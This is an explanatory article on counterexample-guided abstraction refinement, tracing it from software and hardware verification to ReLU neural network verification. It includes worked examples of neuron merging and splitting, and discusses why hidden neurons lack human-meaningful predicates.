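# Abstraction refinement for neural networks without human-meaningful intermediate variables

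## Abstraction refinement in program verification, and the neural network as a target

Abstraction refinement is a technique in formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its specification on every possible input. Most systems have far too many states for a computer to examine one by one, so the verification tool works on a simpler version of the system and adds detail only where the missing detail causes a false alarm. Researchers developed the technique for hardware and ordinary software, and some have since tried to apply it to neural networks. The transfer is awkward because the added detail in software is usually a statement about variables that a programmer named, such as "the counter is zero", whereas the inner values of a trained network have no names and no agreed meaning.

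### Over-approximation and false alarms

The simplest way to get a smaller stand-in for a program or circuit is to group its states. We can model the original as a set of states, some of them initial, with transitions between them. A function h assigns each state to a group, and the groups become the abstract states. The abstraction has a transition from group A to group B whenever at least one state in A has a transition to at least one state in B. Every run of the original, or concrete, system then has a matching run in the abstraction, but the abstraction may also have runs that match no concrete run. Such an abstraction is called an over-approximation.

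The extra runs in an over-approximation do not invalidate a proof of safety. If no abstract run reaches an error, no concrete run does either. A method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds for the concrete system, so proving safety on an over-approximation is sound.

When the abstraction fails the check, the original may still pass it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" for ever, whereas the real light always returns to red. The endless "go" is a spurious counterexample, a violation in the abstraction that does not occur in the original.

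Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "don't know" to every query would be sound. Completeness, which requires the method to settle every query given enough time, is harder. A method that uses a fixed over-approximation cannot be complete, because some of its false alarms will remain however long it runs.

### Predicate abstraction and the CEGAR loop

*Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) shaped software verification with its method for grouping states. The user supplies a list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the program's variables, and the tool puts two states in the same group if every predicate has the same value in both. With k predicates, an abstract state is a string of k bits, so there are at most 2^k abstract states, even if the program has infinitely many states.

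A theorem prover computes the transitions. For each abstract state, program step and predicate, the prover tries to show that the predicate must be true after the step or that it must be false. If it can show neither, the tool allows both values, so a weak prover makes the abstraction less precise but not unsound.

The user still had to choose the predicates. Graf and Saidi advised taking them from the guards (the conditions under which program steps may run) and from the property itself. On a small communication protocol, the guards gave a five-state abstraction after 34 prover calls and 68 seconds, but it was too coarse to prove that messages arrive in order. Adding the predicates in the property did not help. The proof succeeded once they added a further predicate that someone who understood the protocol could think of, namely that the message in the channel is the latest one sent.

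Clarke and colleagues automated this last part. Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement or CEGAR, runs in a loop:

1. Build a first abstraction from the conditions in the program text, grouping states that none of those conditions can tell apart.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds, stop: it holds for the concrete system as well.
3. Otherwise take the abstract counterexample and try to replay it on the concrete system. If the replay succeeds, report a genuine error and stop.
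4. If the replay fails, find the point where the abstract run parts company with every concrete run, split the abstract state responsible, and go back to step 2.

There are usually many ways to make the split. The coarsest one that removes the false alarm is ideal because it keeps the abstraction smallest, but Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard and used a fast heuristic instead. On a Fujitsu hardware design of about 10,000 lines, which two earlier tools could not verify, the loop found a subtle error after three refinements. The method is complete for finite systems like this one and for the class of properties they treated, because every refinement splits a group and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits.

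### A lock and a counter

A short program illustrates the loop. It is one half of a slightly longer example in *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002).

```c
/* LOCK is 0 at the start */
do {
    lock();        /* error if LOCK is 1; otherwise sets it to 1 */
    old = new;
    if (*) {       /* may go either way */
        unlock();  /* error if LOCK is 0; otherwise sets it to 0 */
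        new++;
    }
} while (new != old);
unlock();
```

The property is that the program never takes a lock it already holds and never releases one it does not hold. The program satisfies this property because the loop ends only when `new` equals `old`. That happens only if the last pass skipped the branch, in which case the lock is still held when the final `unlock()` runs.

The first abstraction tracks only the value of LOCK. It permits an abstract run that takes the lock, enters the branch, releases the lock, leaves the loop, and then releases the lock a second time, which is an error. This happens because the abstraction contains no information about `new` and `old`, so the loop test may be true or false.

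To check whether the error is real, the tool works backwards along the run and computes what must be true at each point for the error to follow. Just before the final `unlock()`, LOCK must be 0. Just before the loop test, LOCK must be 0 and `new = old`. Before the body of the branch, LOCK must be 1 and `new + 1 = old`. Before `lock()` and the assignment `old = new`, LOCK must be 0 and `new + 1 = new`, which is impossible, so the counterexample is spurious. Because the proof of this relies on comparing `new` and `old`, the tool adds the predicate `new = old` and searches again.

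| Point on the run | Tracking LOCK only | Tracking LOCK and `new = old` |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the loop | LOCK = 0 | LOCK = 0 |
| After `lock()` and `old = new` | LOCK = 1 | LOCK = 1, new = old |
| After `unlock()` and `new++` | LOCK = 0 | LOCK = 0, new ≠ old |
| After leaving the loop | LOCK = 0 | no state possible |
| Final `unlock()` | error | not reachable by this run |

Two cases remain. If the program skips the branch, it reaches the loop test with LOCK = 1 and `new = old`, so it must leave the loop, and the final `unlock()` is legal. If it enters the branch, it reaches the test with LOCK = 0 and `new ≠ old`, so it must return to the top of the loop with LOCK = 0. The search has already explored that situation, so the proof is finished. It covers every starting value of `new` and any number of passes through the loop, using two bits of information.

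In the full example, the other half of the program needs a different predicate, about a flag called `got_lock`. Henzinger and colleagues add each predicate only to the part of the search where its absence caused a false alarm, which is what "lazy" means in their title. The search therefore doesn't track `new = old` in the `got_lock` half.

### Where new predicates come from

The predicates used to refine an abstraction come either from the guards and assertions in the program text or from a proof that an error path is impossible. The standard way to extract them from such a proof is Craig interpolation, which Rümmer (2025) surveys in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*.

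Suppose we cut an impossible path in two. Let A be the formula for everything before the cut and B the formula for everything after it. Because the path is impossible, A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I such that A implies I, I contradicts B, and I mentions only symbols that occur in both A and B (besides fixed ones such as + and =). The shared symbols stand for the values of the program's variables at the cut, so I describes the program's state at that point, and it is strong enough to rule out the rest of the path.

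In the lock example, we can cut the path right after `new++`. If we ignore the lock, A contains old₁ = new₀ and new₁ = new₀ + 1, where the subscripts separate successive values of a variable. B contains new₁ = old₁. A and B share the symbols new₁ and old₁, and new₁ ≠ old₁ is an interpolant. Dropping the subscripts gives the negation of the predicate found above. A longer path yields one interpolant for each intermediate point, and Rümmer shows that adding all of them as predicates eliminates the spurious counterexample.

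Interpolants are not unique, and it matters which one the solver returns, because an interpolant that explains why one path fails may not explain why the others do. Here `new > old` would also qualify. But with that predicate in place of `new = old`, the abstraction records only that `new` is not greater than `old` after a pass that skips the branch. The abstract loop could then repeat with the lock held, causing another false alarm and another round of refinement.

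Software CEGAR is sound, but its refinement loop can run forever. Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether some finite set of predicates suffices to verify a given program.

### From SLAM to current tools

In practice, abstraction refinement often does return a definite result. The early industrial success was SLAM, a Microsoft tool that checks whether Windows device drivers obey the rules of the operating system's programming interface, such as the rule that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. SLAM starts with the predicates in the rule and gets the rest from proofs that error paths are infeasible. Ball, Levin and Rajamani report in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) that it gives a definite result on over 96% of runs for large classes of drivers. During the development of Windows 7, the product built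 on SLAM found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers after all the other checking tools had run.

They explain the success by saying that rules for drivers are mostly about control flow, so a few predicates about data are enough. SLAM did poorly on other problems. It could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines or prove properties that depend on the shape of data structures in memory. The most important question before applying CEGAR to a target is probably whether it has a short list of relevant predicates, and it is far from obvious that a neural network does.

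Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* now lists the product as unsupported and replaced by CodeQL, a code-query tool. CEGAR is still used, generally as one technique among several. Bajczi, Mondok and Molnár (2025) describe Theta, an open-source verifier that offers a choice of abstractions (predicates, or the exact values of selected variables) and several ways of interpolating. For a 2025 solver competition, they ran eight configurations of Theta in sequence. Three were CEGAR variants, four were other methods, such as unrolling loops to a fixed depth, and the last was a fallback that Theta had used in a different contest.

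*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the main annual contest for software verifiers, with 74 verification tools and 36,402 tasks in C. Each task is limited to 15 minutes of processor time. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. Even when an algorithm has been proved sound, errors in the code that implements it can produce wrong results. Bajczi and colleagues acknowledge some unsound results of their own in the competition, which they trace to programming errors in Theta.

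### ReLU networks and verification queries

A feedforward neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. Most work on abstraction uses networks with the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If V is the list of values in one layer, the next hidden layer is ReLU(W·V + B), where W is the matrix of weights and B is the list of biases. The output layer uses the same formula without the ReLU.

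Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, define a verification query as a triple of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, and ask whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. By convention Q is the negation of the desired property, so any such x is a counterexample, and the property is proved if none exists. They restrict Q to the form "the single output y is greater than c". This loses little generality, because a few extra neurons can turn a more complicated condition into that form. For example, to express "y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃", one can add neurons that compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and ask whether their sum is greater than zero.

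The most common query concerns local robustness. A network that assigns an input x₀ to class c is locally robust at x₀, for a small radius ε, if it still gives c the highest score on every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. P describes this box of inputs, and Q is the condition that some other class scores higher than c. A proof covers all the infinitely many inputs in the box but no inputs outside it.

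Computing interval bounds is the fastest way to try to answer a query. Suppose every value in one layer has a known lower and upper bound. The largest possible weighted sum at a neuron in the next layer multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound. The smallest possible sum uses the opposite bounds. Applying the ReLU to both sums gives bounds on the neuron's output, and the calculation repeats for each later layer.

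One of the small networks in Elboher and colleagues' paper has one input, two hidden neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and we want to prove that y ≤ 3. The first hidden neuron outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is 2 + 2·1 = 4. This bound is too high to prove the property, although y never exceeds 2. For y to reach 4, x would have to be 2 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The interval calculation ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, so the alarm is spurious in the same sense as the one in the lock program.

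Both hidden neurons here are unstable: their inputs can be positive or negative within the region. Considering x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately removes the problem, since the network is linear in each case and the bound drops to 2. In general, once the sign of every unstable neuron's input is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function, and linear programming can settle a query with linear conditions. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k cases, so a complete method always exists.

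In this respect networks are easier than programs, where the search for predicates may never end. The obstacle for networks is computation time. Elboher and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple networks and properties. No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k activation patterns, which is about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

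### ACAS Xu and MNIST

Two test beds recur in this literature. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks for an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers of 50. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs score the possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". A lower score means a stronger recommendation. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write properties that cover large regions of the input space. One property is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.

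MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A classifier for it has 784 inputs and ten outputs, one per digit, and its hidden layers vary from one paper to the next. Nobody can write a formula for "looks like a seven", so queries on MNIST are nearly always about local robustness around particular test images. The networks in both test beds are tiny compared with those in commercial use.

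## What a hidden neuron lacks that a program variable has

CEGAR proved the lock program correct by adding one statement about two variables, `new = old`. Researchers who tried to carry the technique over to networks soon remarked that hidden neurons seem to offer nothing comparable to make statements about. Spelled out, the worry is an argument in three steps:

1. Useful predicates come from variables that have a purpose, such as a counter or a flag.
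2. A neuron has no inner structure comparable to the variable values that make up a program state.
3. So nothing indicates which neurons are alike, or which details of the network matter to the property.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) says that neurons "do not have inner structure", which makes it harder to identify and drop irrelevant information. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) draws the same contrast with predicate abstraction. If the conclusion were right, a spurious counterexample would show that an abstraction is too coarse but not indicate where to refine it, and CEGAR would lose its main advantage. The argument is partly right, but the lack of human meaning is probably not the main problem.

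### Whether predicates need a human meaning

Graf and Saidi's protocol proof needed a predicate from someone who understood how the protocol worked. Later tools could compute predicates by interpolation, which would work equally well if the program's variables had random names.

The same procedure works on a network. Take y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 2, the property y ≤ 3, and hidden outputs h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). If we cut the network after the hidden layer, formula A describes how h₁ and h₂ depend on x, and formula B is the violation, h₁ + 2h₂ > 3. One interpolant is "h₁ ≤ 2, h₂ ≤ 1, and at least one of the two is zero", which limits y to at most 2. Interval bounds already supplied the two inequalities, so the missing predicate was "h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0". It relates two neurons much as `new = old` relates two variables, and we can find it without knowing what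 either neuron represents.

Hardware is an intermediate case. Engineers name the signals in a circuit design, but many of the individual gates and latches (one-bit memory cells) in the compiled circuit have no easily stated meaning. In *NeuroAbs*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the meaning of signals helps with abstraction. In their tool, a language model reads the design's specification and signal definitions, then proposes logic to ignore. For a property about the ADD instruction, for example, it can replace the result of a subtraction with an arbitrary value. A logic solver checks that each rewritten statement still allows all the original behaviour, and a CEGAR loop restores any statement that causes a false alarm.

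Using the language model cut the mean proof time from 607 to 335 seconds with AVR, a checker that works on whole words of data, but only from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds with RIC3, which works on single bits. RIC3 without the language model was still far faster than AVR with it. The language model helped RIC3 more on problems that were too hard to prove, where RIC3 could only search for violations up to some number of clock cycles. In the same time, it reached an average of 225 cycles instead of 129 on a processor called Flute, and 125 instead of 109 on another called Piccolo. In representative cases, the abstraction had shrunk the Flute circuit by about three quarters and the Piccolo circuit by less than a tenth.

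AI systems now also write proofs about compiled software, where registers and memory addresses take the place of named variables. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. This guarantee holds within a model of the processor and operating system. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove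 security properties of the machine code behind the Signal messenger, with about 6.5 million lines of proof.

These results show that a proof can be about quantities without names. They are weaker evidence that a prover can work without understanding, because the source code is public in both cases and the programmers' purposes also shaped the compiled code. Easier proofs have not made abstraction easy. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a verification company, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of abstractions.

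### Local dependence, reuse and short lists

If names are dispensable, the lock program must be easy to analyze for other reasons. One is that each statement involves very few variables. `unlock()` changes LOCK but not `new` or `old`, so a tool can keep the truth value of `new = old` without recomputing it. In a fully connected network, by contrast, each neuron usually depends on every neuron in the previous layer. An ACAS Xu network has 2,500 weights between two consecutive hidden layers of 50 neurons, and bounding one neuron generally requires first bounding the 50 in the previous layer.

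The program also uses the same variables on every pass through the loop, which is why one predicate covers any number of passes. A feedforward network has no loop and computes each neuron once per input, so a predicate about a neuron in the third layer is not reused in the fourth.

This removes much of the benefit of interpolation. A software tool extracts an interpolant from one impossible path and uses it to rule out many others. In the two-neuron example, the interpolant came from the contradiction between A and B, but proving that contradiction already answers the query. An interpolant would save work only if a tool derived it from part of the problem, such as one activation pattern, and could then use it to rule out other patterns.

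Finally, SLAM succeeded because a few predicates about data were enough to check driver rules. The small network above needed only one extra predicate, but there is no general reason to expect a network with 300 hidden neurons to need so few. An interpolant at a layer of 50 neurons may be a long combination of inequalities, each involving all 50. The number of predicates needed has to be found by experiment, and it probably differs between properties. A property that holds by a wide margin may need only interval bounds.

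Even if every neuron in a network had an accurate English label, the network could still have dense connections, no reuse and a long list of relevant facts. Removing the names from the lock program would not cause any of these problems.

### Grouping states and grouping neurons

Neither a neuron nor a single program variable such as `new` has inner structure. The counterpart of a program state is the list of all the neurons' values in a layer. Predicate abstraction can group these lists into abstract states. With the predicates h₁ > 0 and h₂ > 0, the two-neuron network has four abstract states, and the one in which both predicates are true never occurs.

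Most structural work on networks groups neurons instead, which is more like replacing `new` and `old` with a single variable. Unlike grouping states, merging neurons does not give an over-approximation by construction. Suppose we merge the two neurons in the example by keeping ReLU(x) and adding up the outgoing weights, which gives 3·ReLU(x). At x = −1 the merged network outputs 0, while the original outputs 2. Proving that the merged output stays below 1 for x between −1 and 0 would therefore not prove the same for the original. A method that merges neurons needs a separate argument that the output can only move in the safe direction, or a bound on the error.

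Abstraction also needs a way to decide which neurons to merge, and both weights and neuron values give some indication of which neurons are alike. Elboher and colleagues use the signs of weights to determine which merges are safe, then choose among those heuristically. Ashok and colleagues compare neurons' values on a set of inputs. Chau and colleagues call similarity of weights syntactic and similarity of values on data semantic. Syntactic abstraction allows guarantees that are not tied to particular inputs, but in their experiments semantic abstraction reproduced the network's behaviour on typical data more accurately.

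### Different weights for the same function

Comparing neurons is hard because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping the two neurons in the example gives 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which changes only the order. We can also multiply one neuron's incoming weight by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. This turns 2·ReLU(−x) into 0.5·ReLU(−4x), which has the same value for every x. In general, ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. The rule fails for negative a because ReLU never returns a negative number.

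Rescaling a neuron can change whether a predicate about it is true. In the original network, "h₂ > 1" is false throughout the region. After the rescaling it is true whenever x is below −1/4, although the network's output is unchanged everywhere. The predicate "h₂ > 0" keeps its truth value, which is one reason to prefer predicates about signs. A computed predicate can also adapt to a neuron's scale, unlike a threshold chosen in advance.

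Rescaling can also hide that two neurons do the same job. ReLU(x) and ReLU(4x) differ only by a factor of four, but a method that merges only neurons with nearly equal weights or values will not merge them. Chau and colleagues replace a neuron with a linear combination of others, so their method can detect such scaled copies.

A hidden layer without an activation function can be changed in even more ways without changing the function the network computes. Let h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and y = h₁ + h₂. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees replaces its neurons with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and y is now √2 times the first. The function is the same, but the output now depends on one hidden neuron instead of two. In such a layer, the function alone does not determine which neurons matter. ReLU rules out most of these changes because it acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation before it generally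 changes the function.

### The first attempt, on a robot arm

Abstraction refinement for neural networks dates back to 2010. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella studied a network with three hidden neurons that takes the angles of a robot arm's six joints as inputs. Its single output predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. They sought to verify that this prediction never leaves a given interval.

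The hidden neurons used the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope never exceeds 1/4. The curve therefore rises by at most p/4 over a stretch of width p, and a rectangle of width p and height p/4 can enclose that stretch. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with such rectangles, starting at p = 0.5, and passed the resulting over-approximation to a solver. If the solver returned a spurious counterexample, the tool divided p by 1.1 and tried again. This shrank every rectangle of every neuron, wherever the error arose. They describe the refinement as "not guided by the counterexample, but just caused by it".

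The training data covered positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the aim was to keep predictions in that range. After 11 rounds and about six seconds, the tool proved a limit of 0.575 metres. It found genuine violations of a 0.55-metre limit. With uniform precision, even an easy limit of 0.65 metres took the solver 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, 30 seconds at p = 0.05 and about 27 hours at p = 0.005.

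A second experiment showed that, at least for this one small network, a spurious counterexample contained information about a weakness in the network that the refinement step did not use. Pulina and Tacchella added one such counterexample to the 141 training examples, with the correct position from a simulator, and retrained the network. They could then prove a limit of 0.4 metres. For ten control networks, each retrained with one random example instead, the best limit they could prove was 0.47 metres.

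### Structural abstraction and relaxation

Pulina and Tacchella kept all the neurons but described what each one computes less precisely. Their early method is related to relaxation, which replaces each activation function with linear bounds. Structural abstraction instead changes the network itself, for example by merging neurons. As Chau and colleagues point out, it produces a smaller network that people can inspect and reuse, whereas relaxation is part of the verification algorithm and produces no such network. To refine the abstraction, a structural method restores neurons, while a relaxation-based method tightens the bounds, usually by splitting on the sign of a neuron's input.

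Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, show how a spurious counterexample can direct such a split. Suppose the input z of an unstable ReLU neuron lies between l and u. The usual upper bound on its output is the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, which is above the true output everywhere in between. Their example has two neurons with equal influence on the result:

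| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of z | −2 to 18 | −4 to 4 |
| Upper bound on output | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| z at the spurious counterexample | 8 | 0 |
| Upper bound there | 9 | 2 |
| True output there | 8 | 0 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 |

A rule that splits the neuron with the widest range would pick A. At the counterexample, however, B accounts for twice as much error, and splitting B removes its error because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. The counterexample therefore shows which detail matters, even though neither neuron has a meaning. Li and colleagues built this idea into α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and report smaller searches and shorter running times than with established splitting rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. However, the neuron with the largest gap at one counterexample may not be the one whose split shortens the whole proof.

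## Merging neurons so that the output can only grow

Merging neurons is safe for verification only if all the errors it introduces are in the same direction. Merging ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(−x) into 3·ReLU(x), for example, makes the output too high at x = 2 and too low at x = −1. Elboher and colleagues found a way to merge neurons that can raise a network's output but never lower it, and a way to undo merges that raise it too far. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) credit them with the first CEGAR method for neural networks that works on the network's structure.

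### One output and one direction of error

The method requires a query with a single output y, where the property to prove is y ≤ c for every input in some region. The original network outputs N(x) and the abstract network outputs N̄(x). The abstract network is an over-approximation if N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every x in the region, because proving N̄(x) ≤ c there also proves N(x) ≤ c. As in software CEGAR, the tool replays any abstract counterexample on the original network.

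ACAS Xu has five outputs, so the tool has to encode each property in extra neurons. Suppose advisory i has the lowest score at some input and advisory j the next lowest. To prove that j's score does not fall below i's at nearby inputs, we can add an output y = yᵢ − yⱼ and check whether it stays at or below 0 (which treats a tie as acceptable). The rest of the method depends on how each hidden neuron affects y.

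### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

Raising a hidden neuron's value may raise y along one path through the network and lower it along another, so neither overestimating nor underestimating that value guarantees that y won't decrease. The solution is to replace the neuron with several copies, each of which affects y in only one direction.

Elboher and colleagues give each copy two labels. It is *pos* if its outgoing weights are all positive and *neg* if they are all negative. It is *inc* if raising its value can only raise y, and *dec* if raising its value can only lower y. The tool assigns the labels layer by layer, starting from the output, which is inc by definition. In every earlier layer, the sign of a connection and the label of the neuron it leads to determine which copy gets the connection:

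| Sign of outgoing weight | Neuron it leads to | Type of copy | Effect on y of raising the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | inc | pos, inc | Rises |
| Positive | dec | pos, dec | Falls |
| Negative | dec | neg, inc | Rises |
| Negative | inc | neg, dec | Falls |

All copies keep the original neuron's incoming weights, so they have the same value. Each outgoing connection belongs to exactly one copy. The enlarged network therefore computes the same function as the original network, but it can have up to four times as many hidden neurons (up to 1,200 instead of 300 for an ACAS Xu network).

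In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has outgoing connections of weight 2 to an inc neuron, weight 4 to a dec neuron, and weight −1 to another inc neuron. Under the four-way scheme it needs three copies, one for each connection. But the connections of weight 4 and −1 both lower y when the neuron's value rises, so a single dec copy could carry both. Liu and colleagues proved that the inc and dec labels alone are enough for sound merging, which limits the growth to a factor of two.

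This sorting uses only the signs of the weights and the property in question, so nobody has to know what any neuron represents. The tool uses it to keep some neurons apart, roughly as software CEGAR uses a program's guards to keep some states apart in the first abstraction.

### The merge rule

Two neurons may merge if they are in the same layer and have the same type. If both are inc, the merged neuron gets these weights:

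- From each neuron in the previous layer, the larger of the two incoming weights.
- To each neuron in the next layer, the sum of the two outgoing weights.

Merging two dec neurons keeps the smaller incoming weight instead of the larger. Elboher and colleagues leave out biases for simplicity. Liu and colleagues treat a bias like an incoming weight, keeping the larger for inc neurons and the smaller for dec neurons.

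To see why y cannot fall, let u and v be two inc neurons and m the neuron that replaces them.

1. Each incoming weight of m is at least as large as the corresponding weights of u and v. If the values in the previous layer are not negative, the weighted sum at m is at least as large as the sums at u and v. ReLU preserves this order, so m ≥ u and m ≥ v.
2. Suppose u and v contributed a·u + b·v to some neuron in the next layer. That neuron now receives (a + b)·m. If it is inc, a and b are not negative, so the contribution has grown or stayed the same. If it is dec, a and b are not positive, so the contribution has shrunk or stayed the same.
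3. By the definition of the labels, raising an inc neuron or lowering a dec neuron can only raise y.

The argument for dec neurons is the mirror image, and repeating it covers any number of merges.

Step 1 requires non-negative values in the previous layer. Hidden layers meet this condition because ReLU never returns a negative number, but a network's inputs may be negative. In ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), both neurons are pos and inc, the larger incoming weight is 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 3, so the rule gives 3·ReLU(x), the same faulty network as before. One remedy is to shift the input so that its range starts at zero. If x lies between −1 and 2, we can set t = x + 1. The neurons become ReLU(t − 1) and ReLU(−t + 1), and taking the larger weight and the larger bias gives 3·ReLU(t + 1). This is sound over that range but very imprecise. At x = 2 it returns 12, while the original returns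 2.

The argument fails if an inc neuron is merged with a dec neuron, even when inputs are non-negative. For example, y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals x for x between 0 and 1. The two neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, which add to 0 when the neurons are merged, so the merged network would output 0 everywhere. That is too low for every positive x.

The inc and dec copies resemble the upper and lower ends of an interval. After merging, an inc copy's value is exact or too high, and a dec copy's is exact or too low. An inc neuron receives its positive weights from inc copies and its negative weights from dec copies, just as an interval's upper bound is computed by pairing positive weights with upper bounds and negative weights with lower bounds. The abstract network is more informative than intervals because its estimates still vary with the input, but it loses information in a similar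 way. Two copies of one neuron always have the same value before merging but can differ afterwards, and a spurious counterexample may exist only because of that difference.

### A worked example

The following network is based on an example by Elboher and colleagues. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 40.

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)
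- y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 4v₃

All three hidden neurons have positive weights to the output, so all are pos and inc and may merge. The merged neuron has the largest weight from each input, 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 12. The abstract network is therefore 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Its largest output is 48, at the input (1, 0), and this violates the property. The original network outputs 3·1 + 5·4 + 4·2 = 31 at that input, so the counterexample is spurious.

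The tool must now choose a neuron to split off. For each original neuron and each of its incoming connections, it multiplies the amount that merging changed the weight by the amount that merging changed the neuron's value at the counterexample. The neuron's score is the largest of these products. The last row of the table gives the largest possible y after each choice.

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
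| Original value at (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Value of the merged neuron at (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest change to an incoming weight | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Largest y after splitting this neuron off | 39 | 34 | 40 |

The tool splits off v₁, which has the highest score. The neurons v₂ and v₃ stay merged, with an outgoing weight of 5 + 4 = 9, so the refined network is 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 9·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Its output cannot exceed 3 + 36 = 39, which proves the property for the original network. The refined network has two hidden neurons, while the original has three.

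Splitting off v₂ would have given a tighter bound, even though its score is zero. At (1, 0), v₂ has the same value as the merged neuron, so merging caused no error in v₂. But the merged neuron is so large only because of v₂'s weight of 4, which inflates the values that replace v₁ and v₃. Without v₂, the other two merge into 7·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), and y is at most 14 + 20 = 34. If the property had been y ≤ 35, this choice would have finished the proof in one step, whereas starting with v₁ would have taken two splits and ended with the original network. The score also leaves out the outgoing weights, which determine how much an error in a neuron affects y. It is a heuristic that is quick to compute, and a poor choice slows verification but does not affect soundness.

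Merging sometimes wastes effort. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives the example y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), with x between 20 and 21 and the property y ≤ 800. The true maximum is 714, so the property holds. Merging gives 7·ReLU(10x), which violates the property because it is 1,400 at x = 20. The only possible split restores the original network, so the loop checks two networks where a direct proof needs only one. Cohen and colleagues reduce such false alarms by tightening the property along with the network.

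### Splitting and termination

After several merges, each neuron in the abstract network represents a group of original neurons of the same type. A refinement step takes one original neuron out of its group and recomputes the weights. This undoes a merge, and merging can only raise the output, so the refined network's output lies between those of the original network and the previous abstract network. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 at the input (3, 1), the abstract network outputs 6, and a refined version outputs 1.

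Liu and colleagues showed that the order of merging can affect the result when merges take place in adjacent layers. Elboher and colleagues say that only the final grouping matters, which is true within a single layer. Suppose a and b feed into c and d, and all four are inc. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 3, while those from a to d and from b to c are 1. If we merge c and d first, we keep the larger weight from each of a and b, which is 3 in both cases, and merging a and b then adds these to give 6. If we merge a and b first, their weights add up to 4 into c and 4 into d, and merging c and d then keeps the larger of these, which is 4. Both results are over-approximations, but the second is tighter.

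Undoing the merges in an arbitrary order may therefore produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation. Liu and colleagues' tool records the dependencies between merges and undoes a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

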